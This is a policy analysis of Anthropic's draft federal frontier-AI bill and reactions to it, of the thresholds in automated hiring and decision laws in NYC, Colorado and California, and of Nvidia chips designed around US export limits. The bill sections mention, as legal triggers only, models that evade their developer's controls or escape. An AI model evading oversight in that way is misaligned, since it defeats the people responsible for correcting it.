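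The draft used California's thresholds for a catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, the harm had to come from help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack, or harmful action by a model without meaningful human oversight.

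The preemption clause would have left states more power over AI after deployment than before it. According to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), states could still have regulated AI "upon or after deployment" and kept their general laws and common-law remedies. Rules for developers were at greater risk, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the clause could displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Hugging Face attack began during OpenAI's internal testing, before deployment, when states would have had the least power.

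In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. It kept the provisions for licensed evaluators and for displacing the three states' frontier laws. By autumn, people were measuring other proposals against it.

### The bill Politico published

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been giving to congressional offices. A spokesperson confirmed it and said it represented the June framework's proposals, "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). The draft kept the framework's compute threshold but differed on several other points. The table draws on the framework and on accounts of the draft by Bot Mutiny, Stanciuc (*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026) and Hashim (*Anthropic’s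 weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026).

| | June framework | October draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Evaluators | Certify their independence; the government explores licensing and could assign them at random | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves; the developer may pay them if the fee doesn't depend on the result |
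| Grounds for stopping a model | A significant risk of catastrophe, or a missing or inadequate evaluation | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage |
| Who decides | An agency, or a court that the agency asks | A federal court, which owes no deference to the agency or the evaluators |
| State laws | Congress overrides them narrowly, and only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework | Congress overrides state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

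The framework presented its ideas for stopping models as options that legislators could combine, so the bill didn't strictly contradict it. But where the framework offered a choice, the bill generally took the option that limited the government more.

The figures of 50 people and $1 billion came from California's SB 53, where they help define the risks that a developer must plan for and report on. A high figure there leaves some dangers without a plan. Anthropic's draft instead used the figures to limit the government's power to stop a model, and added that the danger must be imminent. A model that could help a skilled group build a pathogen over 18 months poses a foreseeable risk that a developer should plan for, but a court might well find that the risk isn't imminent until the group has nearly finished.

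The list of causes is also narrow, since the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that evades its developer's controls. Expert help with a nerve agent would count as a catastrophic risk under the House draft, which covers weapons of mass destruction generally, but would apparently not be a ground for blocking a model under Anthropic's draft. Poor cooperation with evaluators would apparently not be a ground either. Under the framework, an agency could bar a developer from releasing further models if the developer had given its evaluator two days for work that needed two months. Under the October draft, the government would have to show an imminent catastrophe, probably without the evidence that a proper evaluation would have produced.

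Evaluators who found an imminent danger would have had to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. An evaluator who discovered the danger in the second week of a six-week assessment could therefore have waited another month to report it.

### Sacks and the startups

People who wanted less regulation and people who wanted more both objected to the draft. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on 17 October that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but that the 10^25 threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of the post.

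The compute threshold on its own is low. California's vetoed SB 1047 paired 10^26 operations with a cost of $100 million, and at the same price per operation a run of 10^25 costs $10 million. Many startups raise more than that within a year or two of their founding, and the price of computing keeps falling. The framework's second condition addresses most of this objection, since a startup would also need $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, the latter a hundred times the cost of that run. A bill translating the framework into legislative language should have kept this condition, and if it did, Sacks's startups would be outside it for years.

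His point about the long run is stronger. Anthropic would adjust the revenue figure for inflation, but AI revenue is growing much faster than prices. By 2030, a company with $500 million in AI revenue may be ordinary, and it may also have trained an unremarkable model above 10^25.

### The safety advocates' objections

The people Anthropic might have expected as allies were angrier. Hashim, who edits the AI policy publication Transformer, thought the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, objected that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthropic had warned about this problem in its June framework, calling it "evaluator shopping", and suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. The October text let developers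 choose and pay their own auditors.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that the bill required the court to consider how an order blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but not how leaving the model available could cause harm. This instruction gives the developer's lawyers an argument even after they have lost on the facts, though the court has arguably already considered the harm of leaving the model available, since it must first find an imminent risk of mass casualties or huge damage.

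Calvin also argued that the draft would probably make it harder for a court to block or restrict a frontier model than it is now. According to Hashim, the text would have barred state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

A third complaint was that the bill could not adapt. The Commerce Department would never have been able to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and because the bill would have overridden state laws, only Congress could have tightened the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, said that if Congress was going to override state safety laws it should at least create "a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time". This objection is hard to answer, because Anthropic expects rapid progress in AI and had asked in June for yearly reviews.

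Hashim did credit the draft with good security provisions, and with ways of handling escaped models and automated AI research that the FRONTIER Act lacked. But Anthropic was circulating a weaker bill after the summer's incidents than Obernolte and Trahan had written before them.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him at length. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see what the framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic would ultimately like in law. He conceded most on preemption, saying the company would revise the text to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down its models. He added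 that some members of Congress were reluctant to support any bill that did not constrain regulation.

He argued that courts should apply a meaningful standard to blocking a model, as they do with urgent workplace or chemical hazards, because the power is substantial and open to abuse. He agreed that the standard could not be so high that nobody ever used the power. He said the figures came directly from California law and that it was probably time to look at them again.

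Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, rejected the comparison with workplace safety. He wrote that a dangerous factory does limited damage while the lawyers argue, whereas a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo. Even in workplace law, the government can get a temporary order without notifying the employer first. He wanted officials to be able to stop a model immediately and argue in court afterwards.

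Cimino's worry about abuse is serious, though. Anthropic was already in litigation with the Pentagon, which had blacklisted it, so it had good reason to want a judge between itself and a cabinet secretary. But a rule designed to restrain a vindictive government also restrains a competent one facing a truly dangerous model. The framework handled this better. It would have let the agency act only on listed violations, one of which was a finding of significant catastrophic risk by the evaluator or the developer itself, so officials could not have invented a danger. The October draft instead required Commerce to build its own case, separate from anything the evaluator had concluded.

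### After the leak

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published five principles for federal legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, noted that Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January. The next day Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a chilly reception outside the company.

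Bullock then wrote that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about safety legislation but that people should now judge them by their actions. Amodei replied on 7 December with a post, which the Chinese news site Phoenix translated in 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He promised that Anthropic would support internal risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, a waiting period to slow the use of AI in building its successors, and rules that could delay or stop an unsafe release. He also wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. This position is much further from the October draft than Cimino's promise to make the preemption clause more precise.

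Amodei said the leaked text was an attempt to turn the framework into legislative language, not a full bill or even a first draft. He admitted that staff should not have packaged it to look complete and that the preemption clause was too broad. He also said he had never read it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) adds that, by his account, the team went beyond its intended task.

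This is hard to reconcile with October, when the company's spokesperson called the text a bill and urged Congress to act on its policies. Both accounts may be honest, since a Washington office and a chief executive can have different ideas of what a document is for. But a congressional office that received the text had no way to know that the chief executive hadn't read it.

Senators were meanwhile working on their own version. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block models, and override state laws. Disagreements with Anthropic had put an agreement between John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on hold, according to Punchbowl's sources, as reported in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Anthropic wanted developers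 to disclose risks publicly, but it opposed giving Commerce a continuing power to seek injunctions, which could burden the company much more than disclosure would. The sources were anonymous and may have had reasons to blame the company. If they were right, a single developer had enough influence to delay a deal among senior senators of both parties.

### OpenAI's approach

OpenAI's proposals have focused more on what should count as compliance than on who should be covered. In August 2025, while SB 53 was still a bill, it wrote to Governor Newsom suggesting that California treat a developer as meeting state requirements if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, both of which OpenAI had done. Such a clause would not change the definition of a frontier developer, but it could matter more than the compute threshold,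 because a covered company with the right agreement would have little left to do under state law. OpenAI argued that duplicate rules waste effort without making anyone safer. That is correct for near-identical paperwork, but the argument is weaker where the federal agreement is voluntary and a company can leave it.

The two companies' leaders have also backed opposing sides in elections. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has personally donated to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paid for efforts to counter it.

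### What researchers know about company influence

Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen named agenda-setting as a way the industry shapes policy, 13 named direct advocacy, ten named influence over academics, and nine named control of information. They mostly feared that the result would be no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily over others. The study's list of channels is useful, but it rests on expert opinion, and the channels named most often may not change many laws.

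Amodei's December post gives more direct evidence from one company, although he wrote it to defend his record. According to 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), he said that in 2024 he personally drafted several alternative structures for SB 1047, discussed them with the sponsor's team, wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, and phoned the governor. He thought the bill would almost certainly fail unless at least one large AI company was neutral. Newsom vetoed it anyway, which is also evidence that such access can achieve little. After SB 53 passed, Anthropic pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and Amodei believes it played a key part in Illinois's law.

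He added that each of his newspaper articles had a lot of similar work behind it, which took as much of his time. Researchers who study only published letters and testimony would have missed most of this work, and the public saw the October bill only because somebody leaked it.

### What the case can show about motive

Some readers of the post thought the explanation was obvious, including one quoted by 凤凰网 who wrote that everything Amodei did was meant to win Anthropic more power and control over who could develop AI. The compute threshold doesn't fit that theory well, since Anthropic asked for a lower one than California's and expected it to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

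A lower threshold for coverage may still add little burden for Anthropic. It already publishes a safety framework, system cards and risk reports, so much of the proposed law would require its competitors to do what it does now. Anthropic may also believe that everyone should do these things, but its willingness to be covered is weaker evidence of sacrifice than it first appears.

The revenue and spending tests protect the smallest companies but burden those just above the line. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year whatever a company's size. A developer with $500 million in revenue would pay 4% of it, and one with $40 billion would pay 0.05%. The larger company gains an advantage over the rivals most likely to challenge it. But any exemption based on size has this effect, and without one the burden on startups would be worse, as Sacks would say. A graduated scale of duties would reduce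 the jump at the threshold, but neither the framework nor the leaked draft seems to include one.

Preemption would help every company that sells nationally, including those that would prefer no law. The limits on blocking would help whichever company the government is most likely to target, which in 2026 was plausibly Anthropic. Mowshowitz, quoted by Hashim, concluded that the company was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried that the government would be unable to enforce them against everyone. The drafts fit that reading better than the theory that Anthropic planned to shut out startups. Between June and October, the coverage threshold stayed the same, while the provisions on evaluators, blocking and state laws all became less burdensome for covered companies.

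Under Carpenter and Moss's test, showing capture also requires proof that the company intended the shift and that policy moved as a result. Congress has passed none of these texts, so policy has not moved. The draft doesn't show intention, because it would be the same whether it came from self-interest, from members of Congress who want limits on regulation, as Cimino says, or from a careless staff exercise, as Amodei says. Anthropic's next text will be better evidence than any of these explanations. Cimino promised specific changes on state laws but offered only to keep discussing the standard for blocking a model.

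## Automated decision tools in New York City, Colorado and California

New York City, Colorado and California have rules for employers, lenders and landlords that use software to make decisions about people. These rules apply only if the software contributes enough to the decision. That depends on how a recruiter or loan officer uses its output, which is not in any product specification, so the same program can be covered in one office and exempt in another.

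### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in late 2021, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor check each year how the tool treats applicants of different sexes and races, publish the results, and tell applicants about the tool. The employer can keep using a tool that does badly in the audit, though other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

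The technical part of the definition is very broad. It covers any computational process that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI and produces a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation. Data analytics could include sorting a spreadsheet. The main limit is therefore in the last few words, which require the employer to use the output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

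The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had to say what that meant. According to CIO Dive, it proposed one version in September 2022, revised it in December after a public hearing, and made further changes after a second hearing in January. Under the final rule of April 2023, software substantially assists or replaces a decision only if the employer does one of these things:

- relies solely on the output and considers no other factor
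- uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement

Under New York City's rule, a score that counts for 30% of a decision does not substantially assist it if another factor counts for 35%, though in everyday English it would.

Many comments on the December version focused on this narrowed definition, according to Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence in Employment*. Commenters included the personnel software company Workday, the Society for Human Resource Management, the New York Civil Liberties Union and several firms that sell audits and would gain from a wide definition. One commenter on the page for the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023) asked the city to delete "statistical modelling"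 and "data analytics". NYU Langone Health, a hospital system, wrote that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one year and could not process them without data analytics. It wanted an exemption for health care, mainly because the law makes employers wait ten business days after notifying applicants.

Another commenter, who signed as Tim, thought the city should be looking at recruiters instead. He wrote that they scan a CV for ten seconds and go by gut feeling, and that nobody audits them. His point also counts against the rule the city adopted, which treats such a recruiter's involvement as a reason not to audit the software.

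The city had reason to be concrete, because an employer can check three conditions more easily than it can interpret the word "substantially". Diver would have said that the rule gained transparency but lost congruence.

### How to keep a person nominally in charge

Suppose an employer buys software that scores applicants out of 100, and its lawyers want to keep the software outside the law. They add two criteria, years of experience and a recruiter's rating, so that the employer no longer relies solely on the score. They weight these at 35% each and the score at 30%. They also write a policy that the recruiter makes the final choice and may depart from the score, so that the software never formally overrules anyone. The employer then concludes that the law doesn't cover its software. It needs no audit or notice, and it doesn't have to report its conclusion to anyone.

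The software's score may still determine who gets the job. Suppose two applicants each get 80 for experience and 75 from a recruiter who gives nearly everyone 75, while the software gives one of them 90 and the other 40. Their totals are 81.25 and 66.25, and the whole 15-point gap comes from the software's score, the criterion with the lowest weight. A criterion affects a ranking only to the extent that applicants differ on it, but the city's rule compares weights. If the recruiter sees the software's score before choosing a rating, the score may also influence that rating and so count twice in the total.

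An employer can do all this in good faith, because many companies want their recruiters to decide. Two employers with the same software and results can still have different legal duties because one set its weights differently.

### A search of 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers had complied. In October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell students looked for audits and notices the way a job seeker might. The researchers chose 391 employers at random from a list consisting mostly of firms that had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students had up to 30 minutes per employer to search its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, and the researchers then checked the students' findings.

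Eighteen employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. Wright and colleagues could not say that any of the others had broken the law. An employer with no posted audit might not use such software, might have decided that its software was outside the definition, or might have paid for an audit and kept it private. Some might have sent their notices by email, which the students would have missed because they didn't apply for the jobs.

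Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but, to comply, had stopped using them for New York jobs. Another employer had published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't covered. Several had posted statements that they did not rely solely on automated tools. That does not by itself exempt them, because the law's second and third conditions may still apply.

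An impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination in American employment law. Only nine of the 386 ratios that employers published were below 0.8. But auditors told Groves and colleagues (2024), in the companion study *Auditing Work*, that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and not posted it. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue. The city's penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so an employer with a bad result may find it cheaper not to publish it.

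The sample leans towards professional jobs and the study covers only the law's first months, so the 5% rate may not hold for warehouses or for later years. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city had found one.

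Even the state's auditors reported only *potential* non-compliance. The city has relied mainly on complaints, and applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Inspectors who ask for weights and hiring records could catch employers that don't follow their own policies, but they could do nothing about an employer that has actually set the weights at 35, 35 and 30.

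### Colorado's two laws

Colorado began with a broader law. Its 2024 act covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision about someone's job, loan, home or health care, or were a "substantial factor" in making it. A factor was substantial if it helped with the decision and could change the outcome, so a score that a manager was free to ignore would probably have counted. Developers and users of these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and users also had to run risk-management programmes and assess the systems' impact.

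Colorado's act never took effect. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026 while they looked for a compromise. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that singled the act out as "excessive State regulation", according to Holland & Knight (2026). In April 2026 Elon Musk's company x.AI sued to have the act declared unconstitutional, and the US Justice Department intervened on its side.

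By then, the Colorado AI Policy Work Group had proposed a replacement. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes the outcome as the product of several years of negotiation between groups that wanted more regulation, particularly to protect consumers, and groups worried about costs. Many technology companies had warned that the 2024 act would drive business out of the state. Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May and passed it by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May.

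The new law applies to "automated decision-making technology" that *materially influences* a consequential decision. The phrase came from the work group, whose version, as Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* summarises it, is nearly identical to the enacted one. The bargaining over the definition had evidently finished before there was a bill, so it is hard to tell from the public record which side wanted which words.

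According to Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026), the new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the impact assessments and the risk-management programmes. It no longer covers decisions about legal services. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* also excludes listed ordinary technologies, tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review, and chatbots whose makers neither market them for consequential decisions nor allow that use. The law treats most health-care providers and insurers separately. A company that uses a covered tool must still tell people about it and explain a bad outcome within 30 days. It must also let them correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, offer a review by a person with power to change the decision.

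The test for how much the software must contribute is not clearly narrower than before. An output now counts if it is more than a trivial ("non-de minimis") factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. "More than trivial" requires less than "substantial" ordinarily does, but the output must now affect the outcome, not just be capable of affecting it. Legislators lightened the law mostly by removing duties and adding exclusions.

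### Two readings of "materially influence"

Colorado's legislature let the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, clarify what it means for an output to materially influence a decision. In August 2026 he proposed two alternative standards in the Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Both presume material influence if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker either saw the output or saw information it had screened, and the decision agreed with it. The standards differ over what counts as trivial and how a company can overturn the presumption.

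Suppose a landlord's software recommends rejecting a rental applicant. The property manager reads the recommendation, reviews the applicant's pay slips and references, and rejects the application. The presumption arises under both standards.

Under the first standard, a factor is not trivial if its effect was more than trifling or incidental, even if other factors mattered more. The landlord could escape by showing that the manager had written down a decision before seeing the recommendation, or had applied a documented cut-off, such as a minimum income, to every applicant. This manager read the recommendation first, so the landlord would probably fail.

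The second standard treats a factor as trivial if it was not "substantial", which brings back the word from the 2024 act. The landlord could escape by showing that the manager independently reviewed substantial other information, that the information supported the refusal, and that the manager had the authority and knowledge to decide. The file of a manager who looked for reasons to agree with the software would show all of this, just as a conscientious manager's would.

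The first standard also has a weak point. One example it gives of evidence in the company's favor is that the decision-maker never saw the output. This would let an employer whose software discards 900 of 1,000 applications argue that its recruiter never saw a score, though the attorney general could reasonably answer that the software determined which applications the recruiter saw.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a national business federation, asked for the second standard. In *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on its behalf that the first would cover almost any output a reviewer happened to agree with, even if the reviewer had reached the same view from separate evidence. The objection is fair, because good software and a careful manager will usually agree. The Chamber also feared that the rules would cover scheduling and attendance software, that small firms would give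 up useful tools, and that lenders would have to duplicate notices they already send under federal credit law. The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026) agreed that the first standard would seemingly cover a large share of the ways employers use these tools.

However, the presumption can be rebutted, and the company holds the evidence. If applicants had to prove what the manager was thinking, almost none would succeed. The advocacy groups Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay asked the state for stronger rules in October, according to EPIC.

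Weiser issued a revised draft on 6 October. Later that month, Crenshaw (2026) wrote in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the Chamber still wanted the draft's presumption narrowed. The final rules are due by 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect.

### How California's definition shrank

California's rules for automated decisions take effect on the same day, but their threshold is much higher. State privacy law required the California Privacy Protection Agency to give people rights over "automated decisionmaking technology" but did not define the term. The agency's definition went through three main versions.

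| Version | Technology counts if it |
|---|---|
| 2023 draft | facilitates human decision-making "in whole or in part" |
| November 2024 draft | executes a decision, replaces human decision-making, or "substantially facilitates" it by being a key factor |
| 2025 rule | replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making |

National Law Review's *California’s Privacy Regulator Had Busy November* describes the first of these changes, and Reed and Favagehi, of the law firm Paul Hastings, compare the later texts. Under the final rule, a business substantially replaces human decision-making only if it uses the tool's output without human involvement. According to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority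 to change the decision. A company needs much the same evidence under Colorado's second standard, but there it needs the evidence to rebut a presumption.

The final narrowing began in May 2025, after business groups, state legislators and Governor Newsom argued that the agency's draft was costly, could stifle innovation and took over the legislature's job. Staff estimated that the changes would cut businesses' first-year compliance spending from $834 million to $143 million, according to the non-profit newsroom LAist. They also predicted that 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply. Not all of the saving comes from the wording on human involvement, because the agency changed its definition of a "significant decision" and removed its provisions on behavioural advertising at about the same time. The estimate leaves out whatever job applicants and borrowers lose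 when a company no longer has to tell them about a tool.

Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* reports that by August 2024 California legislators had narrowed AB 2930, a bill on discriminatory algorithms, to cover only employment. It had originally covered lending, health care and housing as well. The advocacy group thought the bill had begun with input from companies such as Workday, which had circulated a confidential model bill to legislators around the country. If so, Workday, which had commented on New York's definition, was also supplying a draft to other states.

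### Calculators, spreadsheets and spam filters

California's 2023 wording was too broad. A loan officer who divides an applicant's debts by their income on a calculator is using technology that partly facilitates a decision, and so is a manager who sorts a spreadsheet to decide on bonuses. If every such use triggered a notice and a right to opt out, companies would have to do the math by hand for anyone who opted out, making more mistakes, and applicants would get so many notices that they would stop reading them. One letter to the California Privacy Protection Agency argued that the draft also exceeded the agency's powers, because "automated" means working without human control and European privacy law uses "automated decision" for one based solely on automated processing.

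The final California rule, as reproduced by the privacy software company Syrenis, excludes calculators, databases, spreadsheets, spam filters and similar tools, as long as they do not replace human decision-making. The condition matters because a spam filter that deletes a job application has the same effect as a rejection. Colorado's list excludes spam filters and calculators outright, but excludes a spreadsheet only if a person must analyse it and it uses no machine learning. A manager who asks a language model to grade candidates inside a spreadsheet is therefore using a covered kind of technology.

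A list of exclusions can exempt calculators without changing the main test, so calculators are a poor reason to narrow it from "facilitate" to "replace". A better reason is that a right to opt out makes most sense when no person has considered the case, and a company that pays trained staff to review each decision already provides much of what the opt-out is for. The narrower test also encourages companies to employ such staff. Finally, so many tools merely inform decisions that a small agency could never supervise them all.

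Consumer Watchdog objected that the opt-out now seemed to apply only where software fully replaced a person's judgement. In the last comment period the California Privacy Protection Agency received 575 pages of comments from 70 organisations and individuals, and its lawyer recommended no further changes. The definition of "artificial intelligence" had also been deleted, and some critics feared that companies would escape the rules by calling their tools AI. The agency replied, convincingly, that the rules cover any technology that processes personal information and replaces human decision-making, whether or not it uses AI. Consumer Watchdog's objection is harder to answer, because a company can choose how many people to involve and how little they do.

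### How long a review takes

The table applies the rules to an employer that uses a hiring score in four ways. The Colorado columns use the August standards.

| What happens | New York City | Colorado, first standard | Colorado, second standard | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software rejects low scorers and nobody reads their files | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A recruiter glances at each score and approves it | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
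| A recruiter sees the score, gives it less weight than other criteria, studies the file and agrees | Outside | Probably covered | Probably outside | Outside |
| A recruiter records a decision, then looks at the score | Outside | Outside | Probably outside | Outside |

An outsider would struggle to tell the second case from the third, because in both a recruiter sees a score and the decision matches it. The main difference is how long the recruiter spends. Reviewing NYU Langone's 368,536 applications at ten seconds each would take about 1,000 hours, or half of one person's working year. At five minutes each, it would take about 31,000 hours, or a year's work for about 15 people. A large hospital system could afford that, but any employer has a strong reason to pay only for a quick look and describe it as a careful review.

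An employer that keeps no records is hard to catch in New York, but under either Colorado standard a company with no record of an independent review would have nothing to rebut Colorado's presumption with. The missing record would matter only once somebody asked for it. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. In the letter accompanying the October draft, his office said it would concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

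## Chip export limits and the processors designed to fit under them

US limits on selling AI chips to China are unusually good evidence about evasion, because the limits are defined in numbers and manufacturers publish the figures for their chips, so anyone can compare the two. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, has revised the limits several times since October 2022. After each of the first two versions, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, brought out products that fell just outside the limits.

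### Two conditions, and chips that failed one

The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that China was using advanced chips to design weapons, speed up military decisions and watch its citizens. It didn't want to stop ordinary trade in electronics, so it needed a definition that would single out the chips used for AI and supercomputers. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export to China any chip that met two conditions, and the Bureau would normally refuse one.

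The first condition was a processing performance score of 4,800 or more. The exporter calculated the score by multiplying the number of operations the chip could do each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. Most chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying by length stops a manufacturer from gaining an advantage by choosing which length to report. A chip scores 4,800 if it does 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

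The second condition was that the chip could exchange data with chips other than ordinary memory at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Developers train large models on thousands of chips, and each chip must repeatedly send the others its partial results. Suppose that in each training step a chip spends 80 milliseconds calculating and 20 milliseconds exchanging data at 900 gigabytes per second. At 400 gigabytes per second the exchange takes 45 milliseconds, so the step takes 125 milliseconds instead of 100.

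Nvidia's A100, for several years the standard chip for training AI, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992. Its transfer speed is exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Both limits are so close to the A100's figures that the Bureau probably started with the chip it wanted to stop and wrote the definition to cover it.

Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. It later cut the transfer speed of its next chip, the H100, from 900 to 400 and called the result the H800. The H800 scored about 15,800 on performance, more than three times the limit, but the rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, and Nvidia had designed these two to meet only one.

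The slower links made training harder, but engineers could work around much of the problem. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which nearly matched the best American ones, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. According to its technical report, 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip were enough to manage the traffic with other chips. This account is DeepSeek's own and leaves out the cost of earlier experiments.

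A year after the first rule, the US government reached a similar view of the chips designed to fit under its limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips outside the 2022 definition offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

### Performance density

The October 2023 revision dropped the transfer-speed condition, as the law firm Baker McKenzie noted. (In its replies to comments the Bureau said that it had kept the condition, but the new definition doesn't contain it.) It renamed the performance score "total processing performance" and added a second measure, performance density:

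total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length

performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Without a density limit, a company could get around the performance limit by selling two small chips in place of one large one. Half of an A100 would score 2,496, well under the limit of 4,800, but its density would still be about 6.0 because performance and area would both have halved. The Bureau set its highest density line at 5.92, again just under the A100's figure, and applied it to any chip scoring at least 1,600.

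| Total processing performance | Performance density | Treatment of data-centre chips for China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence required, normally refused |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence required, normally refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Seller notifies the Bureau, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Seller notifies the Bureau, which has 25 days to object |
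| Anything else | | Outside the definition |

This ended sales of the A800 and H800, and Nvidia designed the H20 to replace them. The H20 does 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second on a chip of about 814 square millimetres, the same size as the H100's.

148 × 16 = 2,368

2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20's performance score is 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold. If Nvidia had made the chip 2% faster, it would have needed to notify the Bureau before selling it. For chips that score below 2,400, the density threshold is 3.2, and the H20 is under that too.

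The density limit made this evasion expensive. A chip with a score of 2,368 needs an area of at least 740 square millimetres to stay under 3.2, while a chip built as densely as an H100 would need only about 120 for the same performance. Nvidia therefore had to use a full-sized piece of silicon to provide about 15% of the H100's calculating power, and a Chinese laboratory needed nearly seven H20s to match one H100 on that measure.

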